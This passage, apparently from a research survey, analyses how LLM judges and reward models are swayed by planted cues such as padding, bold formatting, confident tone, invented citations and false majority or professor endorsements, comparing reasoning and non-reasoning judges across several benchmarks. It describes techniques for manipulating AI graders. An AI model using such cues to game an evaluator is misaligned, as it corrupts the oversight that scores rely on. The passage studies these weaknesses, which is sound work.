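| Continues the supplied text and ignores the task | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
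| Invents content for an incomplete request | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Repeats familiar knowledge | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Answers a question inside the supplied text | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The two reasoning judges lost 25 items in total, 22 of them in the first three rows. No row has more than 17 items, so the exact size of each loss means little, but both pairs lost items in the same three rows.

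In 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs that Zeng and colleagues built for LLMBar, the worse answer replies to a related but different instruction, so it does not do what the user asked. It still reads well, often because a stronger model wrote it. A judge can catch the mismatch by rereading the instruction and checking each answer against it, and a long chain of thought gives it room to do so. QwQ improved on all four subsets.

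Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges also tend to work through a list of criteria, and that this hurts their performance on EvalBiasBench. A judge that scores an answer on completeness, detail and helpfulness credits a long, specific answer several times, and this credit can outweigh a decisive fault such as a wrong fact or a missed constraint. When the answer addresses a different task altogether, the fault is too obvious to be outweighed.

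Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reasoning Is Not Free* when they read cases where reasoning made a judge worse. Reasoning sometimes widened the scope of the evaluation and brought in considerations irrelevant to the question.

This explanation fits the length and concreteness items but fits the continuation items poorly. An answer that continues a story when the user asked for a summary has not followed the instruction, and by the argument above, reasoning should help a judge notice that. But R1 got 5 of 12 right, while V3 got 10. Length may be part of the reason. Park and colleagues kept the two answers in these items within a factor of two in length, the threshold they had found for their own small judge. A judge more sensitive to length could react to smaller gaps. Since the set is public, anyone could check whether the wrong answers were longer in the items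 R1 lost.

Park and colleagues' selection of items makes the falls harder to dismiss. They started from mistakes made by judges such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, none of which had reasoning training, and kept patterns that misled most of those judges. Items chosen this way should, if anything, be harder for ordinary judges than for a different type of judge such as R1.

The prompt may matter as much as the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8% just by adding a few general rules, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction first. That gain is three times the difference between V3 and R1. Huang and colleagues reversed the entire drop in R1's and QwQ's scores on EvalBiasBench by having the models write an evaluation plan first. The section on remedies covers this method, called PlanJudge.

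### The same weights with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached a more favorable conclusion about bias four months earlier. They tested small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with thinking on and off, and showed the judges every pair in both orders.

| Accuracy, thinking off → on | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
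|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

For the 4B model, thinking raised the average of the four sections by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead (few-shot prompting) raised it by only 4.5 points and took 8.2 times as much computation, because the judge has to process the examples for every item. On safety, though, a written rubric worked better than thinking, bringing the 4B model to 95.3% compared with 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a safety verdict depends on a policy that the judge has to know and cannot work out.

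They conclude that a judge needs a minimum capacity, because the 0.6B model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking on. "Worse than random" is probably too harsh. The model failed to give a verdict in the required format on 7.0% of hard-chat items and 4.3% of safety items. If those failures counted as wrong, its accuracy on the remaining items was about 50% for both, the same as guessing. The minimum also depends on the task and on whether thinking is on. The 0.6B model judged reasoning items fairly well with thinking on, and the 1.7B model did no better than guessing on hard chat until thinking was on.

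Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. The largest gains for the extra computation were again in maths and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge items improved little and sometimes fell. Choosing between the two modes helped larger models less, because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

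### Consistency under planted cues

Jayarao and colleagues then planted cues in a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items and measured how often the 4B judge kept its verdict. Most cues were sentences about one of the answers, for example that 90% of people prefer it, that ChatGPT wrote it, or that its author volunteers at an animal shelter. For the length cue, another model made the worse answer longer.

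| Cue | Same verdict, thinking off | Same verdict, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Majority said to prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | 85.3% | 91.1% |

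The study includes no rerun on unchanged prompts, and some verdicts would have changed even then, because the models sampled their output at random, at a temperature of 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with it on. The irrelevant sentence can serve as a rough baseline, since it gives a judge little reason to prefer either answer. Thinking improved consistency by 4.6 points on that test, so much of the average gain of 5.8 points probably comes from less random variation rather than a better ability to ignore cues.

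The length figures also need to be compared with the irrelevant-sentence baseline on the same sections, because Jayarao and colleagues padded only hard-chat and reasoning items. On hard chat with thinking off, the judge kept 84.1% of its verdicts after an irrelevant sentence was added and 59.5% after padding, a gap of about 25 points. With thinking on, it kept 89.1% and 71.9%, a gap of about 17 points. On reasoning items, padding did almost no harm beyond the baseline in either mode. Thinking therefore seems to have reduced the effect of length on hard chat by about a third.

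The true reduction may be larger. The 4B judge chose the wrong answer on about 40% of hard-chat items with thinking off and 21% with thinking on. Lengthening a wrong answer that the judge already prefers is unlikely to change the verdict, so these verdicts mostly count as consistent. This inflates the judge's score more with thinking off, because padding has fewer right verdicts to overturn.

### Why the two studies disagree

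Both studies found that reasoning helped on similar items. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B model improved from 60% to 79% on hard chat, and Huang and colleagues' Qwen3-30B pair improved from 59% to 83% on LLMBar, which supplies most of the hard-chat items. The studies conflict only on whether reasoning makes a judge more or less susceptible to length and similar cues, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

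The most likely explanation for the different results is that the studies tested different models. R1 and QwQ, two reasoning models from early 2025, had clear falls on EvalBiasBench, while the Qwen3 Thinking models from later that year lost three and four items. Jayarao and colleagues tested only Qwen3. Early reasoning training, which rewarded right answers to maths and coding problems, may have made judges more likely to favour long and detailed text, and later training methods may have done so less. One DeepSeek pair and three Qwen pairs are too few to confirm this. Neither study includes a closed model.

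The judges also differ in starting ability, and a weak judge has a lot to gain on length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 study of eight judges, added the same harmless padding to LLMBar answers and found a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar correlated at −0.957 with the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. If anything that makes a small judge more accurate also makes it less biased, thinking would help a 4B model for that reason alone. V3 already got 15 of the 17 length items right without reasoning, so it had little to gain and more to lose.

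The cues also differ. Jayarao and colleagues padded an existing wrong answer, which added words but left the flaw unchanged. The answers in EvalBiasBench differ in content as well as length, so the judge has to weigh a flaw in one against real advantages in style or detail. A judge that reasons may detect padding and still overrate an answer that contains more specific claims.

The two designs measure different effects. If reasoning training changed which answers R1 favors, a test that only switches thinking on and off in one model would not detect it. Running a hybrid model in both modes and its non-reasoning predecessor on EvalBiasBench would separate the effect of training from that of thinking, but neither study did this.

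*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models are still susceptible to judging biases but are more robust on factual content. Its results with endorsement cues belong with the experiments on experts and majorities.

### Larger models and more effort

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) extends the on/off comparison to stronger models on a related task. The models had to decide how far to rely on a source, and the researchers varied how the source presented its methods and statistics. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off, with about 1,900 trials in each condition. A source with plausible methods influenced the models about as much when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid, with a difference of at most 0.03 on the study's influence scale for every model in both modes. Sources with specious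 methods had almost no influence, so the models did examine the methods but apparently not the numbers. Thinking made Sonnet and Opus slightly more receptive to plausible methods, by 0.04. This resembles the results on the concreteness items, where specific figures make a wrong answer seem credible and R1 and QwQ did worse.

Reasoning effort can be varied as well as switched on or off. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared low and medium effort in ten judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge marked 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. Effort affected neither accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, nor leniency, the share of a judge's errors that were wrong answers marked correct. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points,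 and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points.

This is a weak test of whether effort matters. With the right answer in the prompt, the judge mostly has to compare two answers, which takes little reasoning, and both settings allowed some thinking. For 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff also used the verdict of at least 90% of their judge configurations as the correct label, so a mistake caused by a blind spot that all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

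*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) is closer to the question because it measured a surface cue, the position of the options. The researchers ran one model at every effort setting on forced choices and recorded how much its choices depended on position. The share of cases with visible thinking rose from 0 to 21.8% across the settings, but the dependence on position did not change detectably. Even at the highest setting, the model showed no thinking in nearly four out of five cases, so an effect in the cases where it did think could easily have been diluted. The researchers limit the finding to that model and prompt. None of these three studies varied effort while planting length or formatting cues in the answers, a comparison that would show whether thinking helps a current judge resist the cues that misled R1.

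## Experiments that plant length, formatting or confidence in an answer

When a judge picks the longer answer, an audit cannot show whether it is rewarding the length or the added content. In planted-cue experiments, researchers try to separate the two by lengthening an answer, formatting it or making it sound more confident without changing its claims.

CALM, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues built in 2024, tests length bias in the usual way. They collected 500 maths and science questions with definite answers, each with a better and a worse reply, and had a language model lengthen the worse reply without adding information. The edit had to be noticeable without changing the reply's meaning. They then measured the robustness rate.

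### How JudgeBiasBench builds its pairs

JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, covers more cues and adds a check on the edits. It works in four steps:

1. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each cue from HelpSteer3, a collection of user requests with two answers each and a human choice between them. For every cue except length, they kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.
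2. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It put the cue into the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one, and left the rest as it was as far as possible.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, compared the edited answers. If its choice differed from the human choice, the pair was out.
4. Each judge compared the answers in their original and edited forms, and Zhou and colleagues computed its flip rate.

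Zhou and colleagues illustrate the edits with a question about whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. Before editing, the wrong answer is "0.11 > 0.9".

| Cue | The wrong answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Length | "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." |
| Formatting ("beauty") | A bold heading, "Analysis Summary", followed by the same claim in bold |
| Assertive tone | "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." |
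| Concreteness | "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90" |
| Authority | The same claim "according to" a volume called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* |

The concreteness edit also adds a second false claim, and the authority edit cites a book that does not exist. Both edits make the wrong answer worse, so a judge that switches to it is wrong by any standard.

### Results by cue and by judge

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges. The table shows ten of them, with the percentage of initially right verdicts that each cue turned wrong.

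| Judge | Type | Accuracy before edits | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Concreteness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 83.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Very large, no reasoning training | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
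| Qwen3 8B | Small | 75.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Small | 71.8 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Old | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Small, tuned for judging | 66.1 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Reward model on Llama 3.1 | 83.0 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM-RB2 | Reward model on Llama 3.1 | 83.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 6.3 |

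Length and formatting did the most damage of the five cues for every judge here except GPT-3.5 Turbo and Prometheus. Zhou and colleagues call length, formatting and position persistent challenges, and suspect that judges pick up such preferences in pretraining. The size of the length effect varies widely, though, with the share of right verdicts lost ranging from about one in nine for Claude to two in three for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even Claude's loss is hard to reconcile with the near-zero length correlations in the audit by Norman and colleagues.

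Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability helps a judge resist cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had low flip rates over all 12 cues, between 10.2% and 12.3%. But the study includes no matched pair of judges with and without reasoning training, and most of the judges without it are small, old or both. Kimi K2 Instruct, a large and recent model without reasoning training, has an average flip rate of 8.3% over the five cues in the table, against 8.8% for Claude, 13.1% for o4-mini and 14.5% for R1. The reasoning models did clearly better on position, where moving the better answer from first place to second overturned 7.9% to 9.6% of their correct verdicts and 25.4% of Kimi K2's. So the benchmark supports the conclusion about reasoning for the order of answers, but hardly at all for their style. R1's flip rate on concreteness was 10.0%, the highest of the four strongest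 general models. This fits the EvalBiasBench results, where R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on items with concrete details.

Counting flips in both directions makes strong judges look less fragile. Over the whole benchmark, Claude's verdict went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. R1 lost about 5 points, Qwen3 8B about 10 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 21. These net losses probably understate the harm from the edits. The benchmark kept an edited pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human choice on it, which favors edits that made the better answer's advantage plainer. A judge that got the original wrong could then get the edited version right, offsetting some of the losses.

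### Size, training data and accuracy

Large general models were less swayed than small ones, but size cannot explain the difference between the two reward models in the table. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B and were about equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but cues overturned 11.4% of Skywork's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other model's. Zhou and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee robustness. They credit Skywork's larger and cleaner preference data, though the two models' training may have differed in other ways. Skywork, which has 8 billion parameters and does no reasoning, was also less swayed by length than o4-mini and R1.

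A comparison inside one model family gives a cleaner view of size. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, wrote a program that searches for cues nobody has listed yet. A teacher model plants cues in wrong answers, the judge under test explains its mistakes, and the teacher proposes new cues from those explanations. The program confirmed 48 cues for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 with 7 billion and 19 with 14 billion. (Any rise in the error rate counted as confirmation, so some of these are probably noise.)

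But the cues it found for the largest judge did the most harm. The average error rate on JudgeBench rose by 10.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 for the smallest, which had been wrong 48.6% of the time before any edit. The smallest judge was already close to guessing and had few correct verdicts to lose, so its smaller drop in accuracy isn't evidence of robustness.

### Confident and hedged wording

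*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) was the first careful test of how expressed confidence affects judges, but it is now dated because it covers only judges from before 2025. Its benchmark, EMBER, uses 40 phrases that language models often produce, half of them confident ("I am confident that") and half hedging ("I'm not sure, but"). GPT-4o worked the phrases into existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally.

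In one half of EMBER, the judge marks a single answer as correct or incorrect and has the reference answer in front of it. These are the results for 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

| Judge | Marked correct, plain wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
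| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The paper reports that the effect shrinks as judges become more capable. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but GPT-4o dropped 19 points on hedged answers, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped only 5. Hedging made almost no difference to human graders, who scored 87.3% with plain wording and 87.0% with hedged wording on a sample of 100 answers. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", come close to declining to answer, and a strict grader could justify marking those down.

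The other half of EMBER has 823 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the correct answer hedged and the incorrect one was plain, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. When the incorrect answer sounded confident instead of plain, all five judges were slightly more accurate, perhaps partly because the confident phrases could be clumsy, as in the claim that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds.

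The penalty was large enough to reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers. A leaderboard that used such a judge would heavily penalize models for admitting uncertainty.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found an effect in the same direction in a hiring task. Every model tested scored hedged interview answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 for hedged answers and 3.276 for confident ones. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a recruiter might reasonably count confidence in an applicant's favor.

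The newest test, in Yin, Wu and colleagues' *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), used judges with their default reasoning. The confidence and authority pairs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each pair so that the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one tentative, or so that the wrong answer cited invented studies and the right one cited nothing. For the formatting pairs, which used maths problems, it added step headings and typeset equations to the wrong answers and left the right ones as plain text. The length pairs came from an older set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of 500 pairs in which the judge still chose the right answer.

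| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 51.0 |

A confident tone hardly moved Claude Opus 4.6, although the design combined the two effects that EMBER separated. Yin and colleagues report no accuracy on unedited pairs, so the other two judges' errors include any questions they would have got wrong without a cue. This matters less for authority, because the confidence and authority pairs come from the same question set, and questions a judge can't answer should lower both scores about equally. Yet Claude scored 20 points lower on authority than on confidence, and Gemma 42 points lower, so an invented citation can sway even a judge that ignores a confident tone.

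### Whether an edit leaves quality unchanged

A flip is a sign of bias only if the worse answer is still worse after the edit. Zhou and colleagues asked two doctoral students to check 100 edited pairs that had passed the filter, and in 97 the better answer was still better. Formatting edits did worst, reversing the order of quality in 2 of 16 pairs. Rewriting an answer in a structured layout can improve it. In one pair that the filter removed, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the edit turned the weaker reply into a useful guide to arguing well.

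If one formatting pair in eight is truly reversed, even a perfect judge would have a flip rate of about 12% on that cue. Kimi K2 scored 12.2% and o4-mini 13.7%, so neither necessarily has a formatting bias. But with only sixteen pairs, the true share of reversed pairs could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. In the maths results of Yin and colleagues, all three judges chose the right answer over a better formatted wrong one more than 91% of the time, which also suggests that formatting matters little when the judge can check the result.

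Length edits raise a similar doubt. Lai and colleagues checked whether their edits had turned wrong answers into right ones and found that this happened in only about 2% of cases. On RewardBench, padding the worse answers to about twice their length raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 58.5% and that of Mistral 7B from 34.7% to 65.7%. When they cut the padded answers back to roughly the original length, the rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%.

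They did the same with answers that carried a mix of other cues and were only about 60 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). Those cues raised the error rate by about 21 points, and only 2 points of that rise remained after cutting. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 2 points to mean that length is not the key to the effect. But length, or something in the last few sentences, seems more likely to account for most of it. Cutting is a crude control, though, because it can remove the planted cue along with the extra words. It can also cut off the answer's conclusion, and a judge is right to mark that down.

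### Judges that mark padding down

CALM's length test pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding would keep its original choice and appear perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, which revealed that all five of their 2026 judges were biased against longer text.

*Judging the Judges* found that judges from different model families respond differently to filler. It paired each complete answer with an expanded copy that added only filler, and with a truncated copy that lacked content. A judge that scores only quality should choose the complete answer over the truncated one and be neutral or slightly negative about the filler. On an index where zero means no preference and positive scores favor the expanded copy, a Claude model scored −0.12, Gemini Flash +0.24, Gemini Pro +0.40 and a Llama model +0.44. All four chose the complete answer over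 the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three that favored filler could still recognize missing content.

Most careful readers would mildly penalize filler, so Claude's score is not evidence of a fault. The result of Lukassen and colleagues is harder to interpret. In CALM's maths and science questions, both answers reach the right result and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. Padding the better answer makes it less clear, and enough padding may make it the worse of the two. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, so they failed to follow an instruction, but their preference may have been sound. Comparing a padded right answer with a wrong one would settle the matter, because the right answer is still the better choice however wordy it is.

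### What a model filter removes

JudgeBiasBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out pairs in which the edit has reversed which answer is better. The filter drops any pair where Gemini's choice differs from the human one, so it also drops pairs where the planted cue misled Gemini. The scores would therefore barely reflect a weakness that all strong models share, Gemini included.

Of the 500 pairs per cue, the filter removed 209 for length, 196 for formatting, 149 for assertive tone, 138 for concreteness and 120 for authority. Some pairs would have been removed without any cue, because strong models often disagree with the human choices in HelpSteer3. On the three cues that Zhou and colleagues did not filter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o4-mini matched the human choice on 73% to 80% of the original pairs. A filter of similar strength would therefore remove 20% to 27% of pairs even without a cue,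 which is enough to account for the losses for authority and nearly all of those for concreteness. The losses for length and formatting are about 40%. The extra 12 to 22 points come from edits that reversed which answer was better and edits that fooled Gemini, in unknown proportions. The two annotators checked only pairs that had survived the filter. If they also read the 405 removed length and formatting pairs, their judgments would show how many contained a worse answer that Gemini had wrongly preferred.

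Yin and colleagues' results with fake citations suggest that such a filter could hide judges' errors. For quality control, they manually checked 50 examples per cue. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 21% of their authority pairs, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its choice on only 3.1% of JudgeBiasBench's. The filter may explain only part of this contrast, because the questions also differ. A citation can probably make a misconception from TruthfulQA convincing more easily than a poor reply to an ordinary request.

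Lai and colleagues selected in the opposite direction when they built JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten edited versions of each of 620 JudgeBench pairs and kept only the 1,341 of 6,200 that Qwen3 32B got wrong in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 whose two answers were equivalent. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, four of five strong judges did no better than guessing. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7%, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong on only 20.4%. Qwen3 32B may well have failed many of these pairs before any edit, and the filter would keep those too. JudgeBench-Pro shows that cues found in a model with 1.5 billion parameters can accompany errors in much larger ones, but its error rates greatly overstate how often a judge fails on ordinary answers, whereas JudgeBiasBench probably understates this for length and formatting.

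## Experiments that plant expert or majority endorsement

Telling a judge that most people, or an expert, prefer one answer leaves the text of both answers unchanged, so it cannot accidentally reverse which answer is better, as length and formatting edits can. The difficulty is that, unlike padding, a chemistry professor's opinion on a chemistry question is normally evidence of quality, so an unsure judge has some reason to follow it.

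### Crowds and professors who back the wrong answer

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Qian Wang and colleagues attached false endorsements to wrong answers and measured how the judges' accuracy changed. They tested five judges in April 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 retrained to reason like R1. V3 and R1 form one matched pair, and Llama 3.3 and R1-70b form another.

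The test material consisted of four preference datasets and 400 multiple-choice questions. Each preference dataset had 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled better. The questions had ten options each and covered maths, chemistry, history and psychology. They came from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark. Each figure is an average of three runs.

The majority cue was a sentence such as "90% of people believe option A is better." The authority cue differed between the two halves. On exam questions, a named Harvard professor gave the wrong answer as correct. On preference pairs, a made-up book citation followed the worse answer, which is closer to the planted citations of the previous section than to an expert's verdict. These are the results for V3 and R1, as accuracy in percent before and after the cue:

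| Set | Majority, V3 | Majority, R1 | Authority, V3 | Authority, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (mixed tasks) | 70 → 25 | 73 → 37 | 54 → 57 | 68 → 81 |
| Orca (academic queries) | 78 → 42 | 71 → 54 | 73 → 76 | 76 → 77 |
| Py (programming) | 75 → 45 | 74 → 58 | 80 → 76 | 77 → 74 |
| Truthy (factual accuracy) | 62 → 43 | 63 → 50 | 66 → 63 | 69 → 68 |
| Maths | 56 → 54 | 92 → 82 | 60 → 33 | 94 → 91 |
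| Chemistry | 53 → 47 | 76 → 81 | 51 → 20 | 91 → 78 |
| History | 66 → 65 | 82 → 80 | 67 → 49 | 69 → 52 |
| Psychology | 80 → 76 | 82 → 80 | 78 → 66 | 82 → 70 |

The majority cue did great damage on preference pairs and little on exam questions. A professor's word did the reverse.

Wang and colleagues head their majority results with the claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion, but R1 lost less than V3 on all four preference sets, by an average of 20.5 points against 32.5. R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of the four, with an average loss of 28 points against 36.5. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost only 7 points. This brings the average loss for the three ordinary models down to 25 points, close to the 24 for the two reasoning models. These averages support the paper's weaker statement that the two groups are about equally vulnerable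 on preference data, but not the heading.

The paper also probably has a minor copying error in its majority results on exam questions, where the history and psychology figures are identical for both reasoning models. R1's starting accuracy in history is 82% there but 69% in the authority experiment.

### Why the drops are hard to compare

In chemistry, the professor's endorsement lowered V3's accuracy by 31 points, from 51%, and R1's by 13 points, from 91%. V3 therefore had a net loss of 61% of its right answers and R1 of 14%, so R1 looks better by either measure and much better by the second. In history, V3 started at 67% and R1 at 69%, and they lost almost the same amount. The pattern was the same in psychology. R1 was more resistant than V3 only in maths and chemistry, where reasoning had already raised its accuracy by 34 and 40 points.

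A low starting accuracy can also make a weak judge look steady. Under the majority cue in maths, V3 lost 2 points of accuracy and R1 lost 10, yet V3 changed 24% of its answers and R1 only 18%. With ten options, a judge can move from one wrong answer to another without affecting its accuracy. Much of this movement may be noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and Wang and colleagues did not rerun them without a cue.

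These results are certainly noisy. Without any cue, V3 scored 70% on Emerton in the majority experiment, 54% in the authority experiment and 65% in a position test. R1's accuracy in chemistry without a cue ranged from 76% to 95%. Averages over three runs on the same 100 items should not vary that much, so the items, their order or the prompts probably differed between experiments. This variation is far too small to explain the majority effect on preference pairs, but it could explain a ten-point difference between two judges on one set.

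Following an endorsement isn't always a fault either. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers and believes with probability *p* that its own choice is right. A professor, who is right with probability *r*, prefers the other answer. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the judge was right become

p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r.

A judge that is 60% sure of its choice and believes the professor is right 90% of the time should now give that choice only a 14% chance of being right. A judge that is 95% sure should still give it 68%. A judge should therefore keep its choice only when its confidence, *p*, exceeds the professor's reliability, *r*. R1 behaved similarly, mostly ignoring the professor in maths, where its own answers were nearly always right, and deferring in history, where they were often wrong. The experiment counts every switch to the professor's answer as a mistake because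 that answer is always wrong, but the judge cannot know this.

The preference pairs allow an even simpler defence. If the task is to say which answer is better and quality is partly a matter of taste, then a 90% majority is evidence. In one of R1's reasoning traces, the question was what Captain Corelli has a passion for, and both answers said music and romance. R1 judged that they contained the same facts, cited the 90% preference for A, and then gave reasons to value A's extra context. A human grader might well break a tie in the same way.

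R1's deference is harder to excuse in another trace, on a question about the emancipation of the Russian serfs. The model found evidence against the option that the professor had endorsed, hesitated, and chose it anyway without much confidence. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes the same sequence in other models' reasoning, where a correct analysis is followed by the cue, self-doubt, and then deference.

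### When a false authority helped

On Emerton, adding a citation to the worse answers raised average accuracy from 66% to 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may lead the judge to check the claim more carefully. Part of the gain probably comes from a low baseline. GPT-4o rose from 66% to 80%, but it scored between 76% and 80% without a cue in the other three experiments on Emerton.

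R1's rise from 68% to 81% needs another explanation, and the paper's distraction test offers one. Wang and colleagues told the judges that one of the answers "will go hiking this weekend". R1's accuracy on Emerton rose from 68% to 82% when the sentence was about the wrong answer and fell to 56% when it was about the right one, so R1 tended to mark down whichever answer the strange remark was about. In one of the paper's examples, a reference to *Principles of Information Verification* follows a short reply about the Rolling Stones. That is strange in much the same way, and R1 may have counted it against the answer without any extra checking. This explanation fits V3 less well, since the hiking sentence on the wrong answer raised its accuracy by 20 points and the citation raised it by only 3.

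Distraction also affected R1 less than the paper's text suggests. Wang and colleagues report an 18% fall for R1 on Emerton, but 18 points is the average for all five judges. R1 lost 12 points and V3 lost 30. On exam questions, R1 moved by no more than 4 points. The section on remedies covers the prompts that Wang and colleagues wrote to counter these effects.

### "Wait, let me think about it"

The same study examined answer order and found what Wang and colleagues call superficial reflection bias. They argue that reasoning judges learn from text that works through a problem before stating a conclusion, so the judges may treat the first answer as a draft and the last as the considered result. To test this, the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers of each preference pair. This shifted the DeepSeek models' verdicts further towards the later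 answer.

DeepSeek-V3, which has no long-reasoning training, showed the same tendency, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Without the inserted phrase it was much stronger in V3 than in R1:

| Accuracy on preference pairs | V3, right answer first | V3, right answer last | R1, right answer first | R1, right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
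| Py | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

The gap between the two positions averaged 34.5 points for V3, 11 for R1, and 5 for R1-70b, while GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the first answer. If reasoning training caused the preference for the last answer, R1 should have a stronger preference than V3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share this preference because their training data overlap, which is plausible.

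The exam questions also count against the idea that these judges treat later text as a conclusion. V3 was more accurate when the right option came first out of ten, scoring 57% against 37% in chemistry and 62% against 50% in maths. R1's accuracy in those subjects hardly depended on position.

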